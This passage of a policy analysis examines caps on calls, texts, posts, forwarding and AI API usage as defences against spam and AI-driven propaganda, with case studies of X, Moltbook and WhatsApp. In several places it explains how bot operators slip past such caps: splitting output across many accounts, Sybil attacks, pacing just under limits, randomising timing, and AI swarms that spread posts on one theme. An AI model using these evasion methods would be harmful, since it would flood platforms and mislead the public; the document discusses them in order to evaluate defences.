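The FCC also proposed in August 2024 to define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them. Its more recent changes have made some automated messages harder to stop. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that since 25 November 2026 a caller may treat a request to stop an informational message as applying only to that category of message. Callers may also choose a single opt-out method that people must use, where previously any reasonable method was enough. A request to stop marketing still applies to all marketing from that caller.

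### A proposal to replace consent with a cap

On 31 August 2026, the conservative advocacy group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let anyone make non-commercial political calls to mobile phones with recorded or AI voices without prior consent. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), instead of getting consent, callers would have to follow the conditions for home lines: the three-call cap, an automated way to opt out and a do-not-call list for each caller. The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

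Club for Growth argues that the consent rule chills political speech and that AI could help campaigns speak to voters in more languages. It also notes that the FCC already exempts calls about parcels. The National Consumer Law Center objected that approval would increase unwanted calls and could spread deepfakes that imitate familiar voices (Rouzer 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three serving FCC commissioners, told the Associated Press that approval would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

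The cap would do little to prevent such a surge. A group with mobile numbers for 400,000 voters in a congressional district could make 1.2 million calls in a month, or three to each voter. Twenty groups with the same list could make 24 million, or 60 to each voter, and none would exceed its limit.

Swenson adds that groups could use AI to hold live conversations with voters. A cap of three calls a month reasonably limits annoyance from one caller, but a single conversation was enough to change opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Requiring consent also protects people from unwanted calls within the cap, including the first. The cap would be easier for campaigns to comply with, since they would not need permission from hundreds of thousands of strangers.

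### Spam fell in inboxes because of filters

CAN-SPAM worked on companies that wanted to obey it. In a 2005 FTC test, about nine in ten large online retailers honoured every request to stop marketing emails. Spammers mostly ignored the law. Galen Grimes checked samples of spam in the years after the Act took effect and found that only a small minority complied.

Spam's share of email kept rising after 2003, and security companies put it near 90% around 2010. The security firm Kaspersky estimated it at about 47% in 2024. These figures show only the rough direction because different companies measure different traffic, and even 47% would not be a clear improvement on the "over half" that alarmed Congress.

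Filters have reduced how much spam people see. In 2005 the FTC told Congress that less spam was reaching consumers and credited better filtering technology. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. The CAN-SPAM Act helped indirectly by leaving providers free to refuse email, but filters were in use before it passed and would probably have improved without it.

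A shutdown in November 2008 gives clearer evidence of what internet providers can do. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed servers that controlled several large networks of hijacked computers. When the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost immediately. No law or filter changed at the same time, so the disconnection almost certainly caused the drop. Spam returned to about its earlier level within months as the spammers moved elsewhere.

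Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google applies its rules to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day, counting all messages from the same main domain together. They may send that many only if they use technical standards that prove which domain sent a message, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%.

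These conditions resemble CAN-SPAM's requirements for honest headers and opt-outs, and Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* describes the authentication standards as a practical extension of the Act. Google's version is stricter, since senders must act on unsubscribe requests within two days instead of the Act's ten business days. It is also much easier to enforce, because Google doesn't have to go to court to reject email from senders that don't comply.

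Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% reduction. This is good evidence that senders changed their behaviour, since they had to authenticate their email to keep reaching Gmail. It is weaker evidence that spam fell, because spammers can authenticate their domains too. An operator with 100 domains could also stay below the threshold by sending 4,900 messages a day from each, or 490,000 in total. Gmail's ordinary filters would still apply, and they can be stricter with new domains.

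### Robocalls moved from one caller to another

Robocalls have proved harder to reduce. YouMail, a company that makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion in 2019. The total fell during the pandemic, then stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2024. In November 2026, Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still referred to billions of illegal robocalls a month. YouMail extrapolates from its own users and includes wanted calls, such as appointment reminders, so its totals cannot show exactly how many calls were illegal, but they do rule out a large, lasting fall in automated calling.

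Fines have had little visible effect on the worst offenders. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. Many callers are overseas, use false numbers or have no money the government can seize. The TCPA's damages probably restrain established companies much more, since their names and bank accounts are easy to find.

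Cutting callers off from the network worked better. In July 2022, the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying calls from a group of robocallers. It later said the group had made more than five billion robocalls in three months of 2021, many of them offering car warranties. The FCC reported that car-warranty robocalls fell by 99% after the order. The phone companies did the blocking and federal rules gave the FCC the power to order it, so both deserve some credit.

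But YouMail's total rose from about 50 billion calls in 2022 to 55 billion in 2023, so other callers more than replaced the missing calls. The result resembles that of the McColo shutdown, in that traffic from one source fell sharply but the total had changed little a year later.

The FCC has since tried to restrict who can obtain phone numbers. On 19 November 2026, it voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications companies from direct access to US numbers, partly to prevent scam calls, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*. A new number serves much the same purpose for a robocaller as a new account does on social media.

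### Carriers count texts by company

Mobile carriers have gone further than the law by imposing numerical limits on business texts. A company that wants to send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers must register its identity, usually with its tax number, and describe what it will send. T-Mobile sets the company's daily maximum using a trust score from an outside assessment, with standard limits ranging from 2,000 texts for the lowest scores to 200,000 for the highest. AT&T instead limits how fast each registered campaign can send texts.

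T-Mobile's limit is close to a per-identity cap. Buying more phone numbers does not increase a company's allowance, because the numbers share one registration. An operator in the lowest tier would need 100 registered companies to match one company in the top tier. The carriers also require registration for peer-to-peer political texting, so campaigns that escaped the TCPA by having a volunteer press "send" still face a limit.

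There is no good public measure of how much unwanted texting these limits prevented. They did not end text fraud. The FTC reported that Americans lost $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, five times as much as in 2020, even though registration had spread over that period. Losses are a poor measure of volume, because one successful scam can cause a large loss while thousands of failed ones cause none. Losses might also have been higher without registration.

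Scammers can also avoid the registered channel by using SIM farms, racks of equipment that hold many ordinary mobile SIM cards and send texts that appear to come from separate private customers. In September 2025, the US Secret Service announced that it had dismantled a network around New York with more than 300 such devices and 100,000 SIM cards.

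## How do posting limits work, and whom do they catch?

A social media company can cap posts much more easily than a regulator can cap phone calls, because every post passes through the company's servers. But the company usually knows little about who its users are, so it counts posts by account. X introduced a per-account cap in May 2026.

### X's cut from 2,400 posts to 50

Until early May, every account on X could post 2,400 times a day. X now allows unverified accounts 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, with smaller limits for each half hour. The company made the change quietly. Roboin Blog's *Can you only post 50 times a day on X?* (2026) traced it to an edit of X's English help page on 15 May and described a test in which a free account could not post more than 50 times.

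X's old daily limit of 2,400 posts equaled its old half-hourly limit of 50 kept up around the clock, which no person could do. X has not published the new half-hourly limit. Splitting the new daily limit evenly would allow free users about one original post every half hour, so X presumably allows more than that in a burst. Even so, Inquirer's *X now limits free users to 50 posts a day* (2026) points out that people can reach the limit for a shorter window and be locked out before they have used their daily allowance.

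It is also unclear whether reposts count. They did under the old rule, but X's current help page doesn't mention them, and PiunikaWeb (2026) found only one user's unsupported claim that they still do.

"Verified" on X mostly means "paying". According to the German technology news site heise online, the blue checkmark now shows only that someone has a subscription, not that X has confirmed their identity. Basic, the cheapest subscription, doesn't include a checkmark, so its subscribers are probably capped like free users, although early reports implied otherwise. Subscribers with a checkmark probably still have the old limit of 2,400 posts a day, because the help page still mentions it at the bottom.

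X says its limits are meant to relieve strain on its systems and reduce downtime. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* also described them as an incentive to subscribe and possibly part of X's campaign against spam. Social Media Today added that less junk would improve the data X feeds to its chatbot, Grok. X's stated reason does not easily explain why subscribers are exempt, since their posts use as much capacity as anyone else's, though subscribers do help pay for it. X had also tied limits to payment before. In July 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, it temporarily let verified accounts read 6,000 posts a day and most others 600, as Fortune (2023) reported.

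X has published no measurement of the cap's effect on spam. Outsiders would struggle to estimate the effect, because X was also suspending bots in large numbers. Nikita Bier, its head of product, put the rate at 208 a minute in April, according to Roboin Blog's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), which would be about 300,000 a day. X once reported a 70% fall in spam, but according to a second Fortune article (2023), this followed a new inbox filter that let users refuse private messages from unverified strangers.

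The cap did not end automated replies. In July 2026, Bier said X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write replies, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. The same number of free accounts could post 8.4 million replies a day without breaking the limit. Bier also described a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. X relies heavily on detecting automation, regardless of how much an account posts. Social Media Today reported Bier's warning that X will probably suspend any account where "a human is not tapping on the screen".

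### Fifty posts a day as a sign of a bot

Researchers had used the same number a decade earlier for a different purpose. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Bence Kollanyi, Philip Howard and Samuel Woolley of the Computational Propaganda Project classed a Twitter account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with the election hashtags they were tracking. They acknowledged that very active people could reach this rate, especially by retweeting, but news reports often left out that caution and called the accounts bots. DFRLab chose higher numbers in 2017, treating 72 posts a day (one every ten minutes for twelve hours) as suspicious and 144 as highly suspicious.

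Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist, and Michael Kreil, a data journalist, argued that the 50-post threshold was arbitrary and caught people who simply post a lot. They also inspected hundreds of accounts that other studies had classified as bots with Botometer, a tool that scores accounts on many features besides volume. Most belonged to people using Twitter in ordinary ways, and Gallwitz and Kreil found no bots of the kind the studies described. Their check shows how easily a plausible test for automation can go wrong when nobody looks at the accounts, though it does not measure the error rate of the 50-post rule.

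Research on who shares fake news gives stronger evidence that people can post at volumes that look automated. In 2019, Nir Grinberg and colleagues reported on 16,442 Twitter accounts matched to American voter records. Sixteen of these accounts, about 0.1%, shared nearly 80% of the links to fake news sites during the 2016 campaign. The typical member of this group posted about 71 times a day, while the typical person in the sample posted once every ten days. Grinberg and colleagues suspected that software was doing some of the posting.

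In *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter* (*Science*, 2024), Sahar Baribi-Bartov, Briony Swire-Thompson and Grinberg repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 664,391 voters. They found that 2,107 people, about 0.3% of the sample, accounted for 80% of the fake news shared. Women, older adults and registered Republicans were overrepresented among them, and 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform followed at least one. These people appeared to reach that volume by persistently retweeting by hand rather than by using software.

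A few thousand people produced most of the problem, so a cap on volume could in principle reduce it while affecting almost no one else. But those people were real citizens sharing mostly lawful material, and they did it by retweeting, so X's cap wouldn't affect them if reposts don't count toward it.

A cap does not require anyone to decide whether an account is a machine. People who reach it lose some posts for the day, which is milder than being wrongly labeled as bots. X blurred this distinction when, according to PiunikaWeb, it showed some users who could not post the message "This request looks like it might be automated." Paying users had seen the message too, so some of these errors probably came from X's bot detection rather than the cap.

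### Moltbook, where every account is a machine

Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, lets only AI agents post. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site and decide whether to post. People can read the posts but are supposed to take part only through their agents.

Moltbook's stated limits allow established agents to post once every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, almost the same as X's cap for people. They may also write 50 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. In its first 24 hours, an agent may post once every two hours and write 20 comments. The site counts by API key, the password each agent uses, so someone could get around the limits by running many agents, which is known as a Sybil attack.

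These limits did not work at first. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts had written 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected, or 32.4%. Nearly all the comments with a usable timestamp were from a single day, 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds, which suggests one script working through a list. The 32.4% probably overstates their share of all comments on the site, where agents wrote about 3.9 million in the first two weeks.

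On 5 February the four accounts wrote at least 118,199 comments. A limit of 50 each would have held them to 200. Moltbook had announced comment limits on 31 January, but Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that these had no visible effect, and the number of comments on 5 February suggests that the site was not enforcing them. Moltbook introduced stricter caps on new agents on 8 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that these cut agents' first-day activity by 88%, the clearest measured effect of a posting limit on AI agents so far.

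A limit on new agents did not hold down the total number of posts. On 11 and 12 February, agents created up to 148,897 posts a day, while comments fell below 10,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this surge, like the other large swings in activity, to changes in the instruction files that Moltbook supplies and agents regularly fetch. In March, a redesign of the routine that agents follow at each check-in halved the number of daily posts. Requests to upvote good posts or stay on topic had little effect until they became explicit steps in that routine. Moltbook could therefore reduce volume by rewriting the instructions, but only because its agents followed them, and the operator of a propaganda campaign writes its own.

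Li also found that each of the four accounts posted comments that varied more than an ordinary agent's. Searching for repeated text would probably have missed these accounts, but counting comments would have caught all four within minutes.

Most agents would never reach a cap of 50. Li sorted them by how regularly they posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Li took a ratio below 0.5 (steady posting) as a sign that the agent was running on its own schedule, and a ratio above 1 (irregular posting) as a sign that a person was prompting it. The steady agents posted a median of 11.3 times a day and the irregular ones 5.0. Regularity might identify a slow bot that a cap would miss, though an operator can add random delays to make its posting look irregular.

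A posting cap restricts output more effectively when a few accounts produce most of it than when thousands each produce a little. Tunguz (2026), an investor who collected 98,353 posts from the first days, found that agents shared the posting far more equally than people do on human networks, where a common rule of thumb is that 1% of users create most of the content. But over 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posting was more concentrated than on the human platforms they used for comparison. Bulk posters may have taken over after the first days.

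### Choosing the number

To choose a threshold, a platform needs to know how much ordinary people post as well as how much bots do. X publishes neither. Social Media Today says that 80% of X users never post, but gives no source. *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, a 2019 Pew Research Center study of American adults, has better figures. The median user posted twice a month. The most active tenth wrote 80% of all tweets, and the median member of that tenth posted 138 times a month, or four to five times a day.

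These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people would exceed a cap. The median of the top tenth is the 95th percentile of all users. Suppose that the logarithm of monthly posts follows a bell curve, as quantities with a few very large values often roughly do. A curve that passes through 2 posts at the median and 138 at the 95th percentile has a standard deviation of ln(138 ÷ 2) ÷ 1.645, or about 2.57. The share of people who average more than C posts a month is then

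1 − Φ(ln(C ÷ 2) ÷ 2.57)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, which gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For 50 posts a day, C is 1,500 and the share is about 0.5%.

Suppose a platform has a million people and 10,000 automated accounts. 1,000 of the accounts are fast bots that each try to post 1,000 times a day, and the other 9,000 are slow bots that each post 11 times a day, like the steady agents on Moltbook. Without a cap, the bots together publish 1,099,000 posts a day.

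| Daily cap | People whose average exceeds it | Bots it stops | Bot posts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | About 20 | 0 | 1,099,000 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 1,000 | 199,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 149,000 |
| 20 | 13,000 | 1,000 | 119,000 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A cap of 50 posts removes 86% of the bots' posts, although it doesn't affect nine-tenths of the bots. It also catches five people for every bot, because there are far more people than bots.

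Most of the benefit comes from any cap that fast bots exceed. A cap of 100 removes 82% of bot posts and catches fewer than half as many people as a cap of 50. A cap of 20 removes only three percentage points more than a cap of 50 and catches another 8,000 people. Only a cap of 10 or lower affects the slow bots, and a cap of 10 catches 26,000 people while removing a single post from each slow bot.

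The estimate for people is probably too high. The curve implies that the top tenth write about 90% of posts, whereas Pew found 80%, so the curve overstates the number of very heavy posters. Pew's figures also combine original posts with replies, which X counts separately. But averages don't show busy days. A football fan who averages ten posts a day may write 80 during a cup final, and heise online found several users who had already reached X's limit within days of the change. A platform would do better to look at each person's busiest day of the year than at their average. Before enforcing a proposed cap, it could also run the cap silently for a few weeks and record whom it would have stopped.

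The example also assumes that bot operators don't respond to the limit. An operator who learns the limit can slow each fast bot to 49 posts a day and spread the remaining posts over more accounts. The fan has only one account and is posting about a single cup final, so can't spread the posts out in the same way.

### Live reporters, alerts and the price of an exemption

Heavy posting is often most valuable when it is concentrated in a few hours. A reporter who posts an update from a protest every five minutes uses up 50 posts in about four hours. Tech-ish (2026) lists citizen journalists and breaking-news accounts among those hurt by X's cap, which it calls "a paywall on participation". Some can get around the cap by posting updates as replies to their first post, if X counts those against the larger allowance, but readers may be less likely to see them.

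Posting limits can also catch emergency alerts. X permits automated accounts that post earthquake and disaster warnings, and lets one operator run separate accounts for different cities, but the limits apply to automated posts too. Government agencies usually have a badge, which should exempt them, but a volunteer who runs an unpaid earthquake account could reach the limit during a long series of aftershocks.

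In early 2023, Twitter limited free automated posting to 1,500 posts a month, an average of 50 a day. Offices of the US National Weather Service warned that they might no longer be able to post every alert automatically. In May, Twitter restored free access for public services that post weather, transport and emergency information. The exemption depended on who the sender was, so Twitter had to decide which organisations qualified.

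A better-designed cap would solve much of this without exemptions. Under a plain daily limit, unused posts do not carry over. A token bucket that holds 200 posts and refills at 50 a day would let a reporter who had been quiet all week publish about 220 posts during a ten-hour event. A bot that posted constantly would gain little. Over 30 days it could publish at most 200 + 50 × 30 = 1,700 posts, 13% more than under a strict cap of 50 a day.

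X sells the exemption instead. Charging has some merit, because a subscription costs spammers money and leaves a payment record that X could use to connect accounts with the same owner. But the price per post is tiny for anyone who posts in bulk. If subscribers can still post 2,400 times a day, an account paying $10 a month could publish 72,000 posts in 30 days, or 72 posts for each cent.

Ki Young Ju, chief executive of the cryptocurrency data company CryptoQuant, complained before the cap that bots were already paying to spam, according to Crypto News Australia's *Crypto Bots Run Wild as X Cracks Down on the Wrong Users*. This is easy to believe, because Bier said most of the 42,000 accounts in the July sweep were trying to build an audience so that AI companies would pay them for promotion, and a spammer with that plan can treat a subscription as a business expense.

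A state-backed campaign that can pay its staff can also pay for checkmarks. An activist usually earns nothing from posting, and may not want to pay even if they can afford it, because paying by card gives X a name to attach to the account. That matters to someone who relays protest videos out of a country where doing so is a crime.

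## Is it better to limit spreading than posting?

A cap on posting restricts only the person who writes a message, while a limit on spreading also restricts everyone who passes it on. This makes spreading limits more useful against material that travels mainly through retweets, as the Russian posts of 2016 and the fake news of 2020 did.

A messaging app can limit how many chats a user may forward a message to. A social media platform can stop recommending a post that is spreading unusually fast, or cap the likes and shares each post can collect. Forwarding limits have been in use the longest, on WhatsApp since 2018.

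### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

Early versions of WhatsApp let people forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. The company began cutting that number after critics blamed rumours on the app for mob killings in India, its biggest market, which had 200 million users at the time, according to Fortune (2018).

| Date | Most chats per forward |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20, or 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 everywhere |
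| April 2020 | 1, if people have already forwarded the message many times |
| 2022 | 5, including only 1 group, if anyone has already forwarded the message |

WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced the first of these limits as a test. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks trial versions of the app, reported the 2022 change when it appeared. The restriction on groups matters because one forward to a group can reach hundreds of people.

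WhatsApp says its earlier limits reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. About three weeks after adding another limit in April 2020, it announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages (The Jakarta Post, 2020; Techzim, 2020). The company did not explain how it calculated either figure, and neither measures how many people false messages reached. Forwarding had also surged early in the pandemic, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Still, a drop that large in three weeks is hard to explain without the limit.

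WhatsApp can limit forwarding without reading messages, which it encrypts so that only the sender and recipient can see them. WABetaInfo explains that each message carries a hidden counter that goes up when someone forwards it. The counter does not record who sent the message.

However, the counter applies to a single copy of the message, so someone who saves a picture and sends it as a new one probably starts again from zero. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get round the limits. Where WhatsApp had marked an item as forwarded many times, 59% of its duplicates lacked the mark. Some of these may have been early copies that had not yet been forwarded enough to be marked, but the one-chat limit did not apply to them either.

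The limits also apply to each act of forwarding, so a user can still reach many chats by forwarding the same message repeatedly. MacRumors (2020) noted that this takes a lot of manual effort. That effort deters people, but software could automate the forwarding, so restricting an automated campaign would also require a limit on forwards per day.

### Which messages a limit stops

Whether a forwarding limit stops a message or only slows it depends on how many new sharers each sharer produces. Suppose that every group has 100 members, no one belongs to two groups, and one recipient in 50 forwards the message to as many groups as the app allows. With a limit of five groups, each sharer reaches 500 people and produces 10 new sharers. With a limit of one group, each sharer reaches 100 people and produces two. Starting from one person, the message gains about 1,000 new sharers in the third round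 under the five-group limit and in the tenth round under the one-group limit, so the tighter limit slows the message but doesn't stop it.

If instead only one recipient in 200 forwards the message, each sharer produces on average 2.5 new sharers under the limit of five. Under the limit of one, each produces only 0.5, and the message dies out. A tighter limit therefore stops mildly interesting messages and only delays the most contagious ones.

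*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated how forwarding limits delay a rumour on real networks. It used data from more than 6,000 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linking any two groups that shared a member. Each rumour started with one random user and spread like a disease, with a forwarding limit of 5, 20 or 256 groups. A limit of five slowed the rumour by up to a hundredfold compared with 256, but a highly contagious message still reached everyone in the connected network.

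Delay helps if people lose interest in the meantime, and 80% of the images that the researchers tracked lasted no more than two days. But when the simulation used the real gaps between posts, a message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes despite the limit of five. Fact-checkers would rarely finish in that time. Melo and colleagues suggested temporarily restricting suspect content and users, especially during elections. That would again require judging messages, which the app's owner cannot read.

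The simulations cover only public groups, and they predate the one-chat limit, which would have slowed the rumour further.

### Rumours that change on the way

Limits on sharing may also improve the accuracy of what people receive, even if nobody checks it. *Learning through the grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2022) models messages that can change, by accident or on purpose, each time someone passes them on. In one of its examples, a tweet invited people to a "street style shooting" for a fashion brand at Oxford Circus in London, and within minutes other users had turned it into a report of gunfire.

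In their numerical example, everyone hears from three people, each of whom hears from three more. A true message has a 15% chance of becoming false at each step, including when its source first learns the fact, and a false message never becomes true again. The table shows the results for one person at the centre of the network.

| Steps from the person | Messages | Chance that each is still true |
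|---|---|---|
| 0 (own observation) | 1 | 85% |
| 1 | 3 | 72% |
| 2 | 9 | 61% |
| 3 | 27 | 52% |
| 4 | 81 | 44% |

Distant messages are the least reliable and by far the most numerous. With no limit, the person ends up with 58 true messages and 63 false ones, so believing the majority would be a mistake. A cap on depth limits how many times people can relay a message. If the platform uses one to block messages from four steps away, 22 true and 18 false ones remain.

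A platform that cannot track how far messages have travelled can instead cap breadth, the number of people each user shares with. In the paper's diagram, cutting breadth from three to two leaves 19 true and 12 false messages, though the assumptions would give only about 16 true messages out of 31 on average. Even at that average, the share of true messages rises a little, because a narrower network loses more distant sources than near ones. WhatsApp's one-chat rule combines limits on distance and breadth by narrowing sharing only after a message has travelled several steps.

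The paper also derives the distance at which false messages overtake true ones. Let a be the higher and b the lower of the two chances of a change at each step, from true to false or from false to true. A message is more likely to be true than false, whichever way the errors lean, if it has travelled fewer than

T = ln(½ × (1 − b/a)) ÷ ln(1 − a − b)

steps, counting the source's own observation as the first. In the example, a is 0.15 and b is 0, so T is about 4.3, which is why the cap blocks messages that have been through five. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.03, T is 7.5. If the two chances are equal there is no such distance, and extra messages never mislead on average, however far they have come.

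The depth cap in the example loses 36 of the 58 true messages. Its benefit depends on messages changing as they travel. Tapping "forward" copies a message exactly, so a campaign's lie is as false after one step as after ten, and no depth cap filters it out. But people alter much of what they share. Jackson and colleagues cite a meme that users reposted more than 470,000 times, changing it in about 11% of cases.

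Their model places deliberate liars in the network at random, and they acknowledge that people who want to manipulate others may choose where to appear. The operator of an AI swarm would certainly choose. Its accounts can befriend their targets, so false messages arrive from one step away, where messages are most reliable in the model.

### Pausing items that spread fast

In 2020, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "circuit breakers" for social media, modeled on the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Platforms would temporarily stop recommending fast-growing posts about the coronavirus, but people could still post and send them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* describes a version triggered by how fast people interact with a post, whatever its content, which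 platforms can measure in real time. Reviewers would then judge the content and either remove the post or lift the restriction. Karen Kornbluh, a policy expert who supports the idea, told Fortune (2020) that it gives platforms "time to decide if it violates their rules".

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect of such pauses in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They fitted a model to 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation during the 2020 US election. Making a story 10% less viral, four hours after it took off, reduced the total number of posts about it by 45%. The effect is larger than 10% because each prevented share also prevents the shares that would have followed. Stopping all posts about the story at the same point reduced the total by only slightly more, 56%.

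These figures assume that the platform acts on every false story, and the benefit shrinks sharply if it catches only some. The researchers therefore tested a more realistic combination, in which the platform:

- makes 5% of the content 10% less viral after two hours, and removes a fifth of that content after four;
- prompts users to think before sharing, which reduces sharing by 10%;
- keeps existing bans in place, and bans verified or very popular accounts that spread three false stories.

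Together these measures reduced misinformation by 53%, and a stricter version reduced it by 63%. Most of them require someone to recognise misinformation first. A platform that wanted to slow false stories without judging which ones are false would have to slow every story that grows quickly, and nothing in the model suggests that this would reduce the spread of false news more than that of true news.

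The simulated pauses also applied to whole stories rather than single posts, and the researchers had used search terms to gather the posts for each story. Deciding which posts belong to a story is a judgement about content, even if nobody asks whether the story is true.

Facebook used such a pause in autumn 2020, when it reduced the spread of a New York Post article about corruption allegations involving Joe Biden's family while it waited for fact-checkers. Zuckerberg (2024), chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to Congress that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that "we shouldn't have demoted the story". He added that Meta no longer demotes items in the US while it waits for fact-checkers.

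Facebook had singled out the article after the FBI warned it about a possible Russian operation. A trigger based on speed would have made it harder to accuse the company of taking sides, but would probably have caught the article anyway, along with much other breaking news. Someone also has to decide when to end a pause. Meta has since announced that it will replace its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users, which have been slow to appear on X.

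### A ceiling on engagement

Wendy Tam, who teaches political science, computer science and law at Vanderbilt University, proposes limiting the engagement (likes, shares and similar reactions) that any single item can attract (*Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves*, 2025). The limit would apply whatever the item is about, so it needs no reviewers. She does not suggest a number.

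Tam starts from Zuckerberg's account of Meta's research, which found that the closer a post comes to breaking Meta's rules, the more people engage with it on average, even if they later say they dislike it. Meta responded by training AI to recognise these borderline posts and showing them to fewer people. Tam objects that this requires someone to draw the line between allowed and banned posts, and software to judge how close each post comes to it. Engagement is much easier to measure, and platforms already measure it. If borderline posts attract more engagement, she argues, a ceiling on engagement will restrain them without anyone having to assess them.

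A ceiling on spreading may still mostly restrict ordinary posts, even if borderline posts are more likely to reach it. Suppose that 1% of posts are borderline, and that 5% of borderline posts and 1% of ordinary posts would reach the ceiling. Out of a million posts, 500 borderline ones and 9,900 ordinary ones would reach it, so about 95% of the restricted posts would be ordinary.

Tam has another argument that avoids this problem. She considers very uneven amplification harmful in itself, because it lets a few speakers decide what everyone else hears. If a single tweet dominated discussion of the Super Bowl, she would limit it whether or not it was true, since people could still discuss the game through other posts. Her argument is consistent, but it treats popularity as a harm, and many of the people who chose to share the tweet would disagree.

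Her main example is a false claim about the 2020 election. On 5 November, the activist James O'Keefe posted a video alleging that a Pennsylvania postmaster had ordered staff to backdate postal ballots, a story he later retracted. More than 81,000 users interacted with his posts, producing over 122,000 tweets. Almost all the discussion came from people retweeting him. A cap of 10,000 retweets would have prevented more than 90% of those tweets, unless people had uploaded the video again.

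Tam accepts that a ceiling would also limit harmless posts, such as Lionel Messi's after Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, which received over 75 million likes. But she argues that popular speakers have other channels. Taylor Swift has her own website as well as 283 million Instagram followers. News of disasters and protest movements can spread through newspapers and broadcasters, and Tam thinks it should, because a story carried by many independent sources is more reliable than one that depends on a single post.

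This reply is much weaker for people who are not famous. Tam says that the video of George Floyd's death can and ideally should reach the public through several news organisations. But journalists often discover an eyewitness video because it is already spreading, and a ceiling could stop it before an editor saw it. Where the government controls the press, no editor may be willing to use it. If likes from bots counted towards the ceiling, attackers could also use up an opponent's allowance within minutes.

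Tam doesn't expect platforms to adopt a ceiling voluntarily, because engagement brings in advertising revenue and a platform that reduced engagement would lose users to its competitors. She describes the design of a suitable law as unresolved, and it is uncertain whether US courts would uphold one. The alternatives she discusses include making chronological feeds the default and taxing digital advertising. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50% tax on annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million.

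### Many messages on one theme

In a footnote, Tam admits that a simple count of likes or retweets would encourage people to post similar versions of the same item. She suggests detecting these with tools such as YouTube's Content ID, which finds copies of videos, or with language models. Matching altered copies of a video is fairly mechanical, but with text, someone has to decide when two posts make the same point. A rule that counted such posts together would limit how widely people could share an opinion, and could restrict a movement such as #MeToo, in which many people told similar stories. Tam avoids this by applying the ceiling only to single items, not to topics.

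An AI swarm could spread a message widely without reaching a ceiling on shares per post. If the ceiling were 10,000 shares, a thousand accounts could each write a different post on the same theme and receive 100 shares. The posts would get 100,000 shares in total, but each would be at 1% of the ceiling. The ceiling would work better against older botnets, in which thousands of accounts promote one message, so it would give their operators a reason to switch to swarms. Tam's advice to trust stories that come from many independent sources would then help those operators, because a swarm is designed to look like many independent sources.

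## Can the limit be placed on use of the AI model?

An AI swarm can stay under a platform's limits by dividing its posts among many accounts, but its operator still needs a language model to write them all. If the operator rents that model from an AI company, the company can count all the text, whichever accounts and platforms it is posted on.

### What AI companies limit now

AI companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive text. Anthropic caps each customer's monthly spending, as well as the requests, input tokens (text the model reads) and output tokens (text it writes) allowed per minute. The lowest standard tier caps spending at $500 a month, and the next two raise the cap to $1,000 and $200,000. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, the lowest tier allows 4,000 requests a minute and as much output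 as for Opus 5.5. OpenAI has a similar system and automatically moves customers to higher limits as they buy more credit.

Both companies give abuse as a reason for these limits, but OpenAI's example is a customer who sends so many requests that OpenAI's servers fail. Propaganda strains a server no more than other text does. The other reasons are fair access, managing server load and, at Anthropic, preventing accidental overspending by customers. Anthropic does start some new customers below its standard limits to prevent fraud and abuse, then raises the limits as they build up a history.

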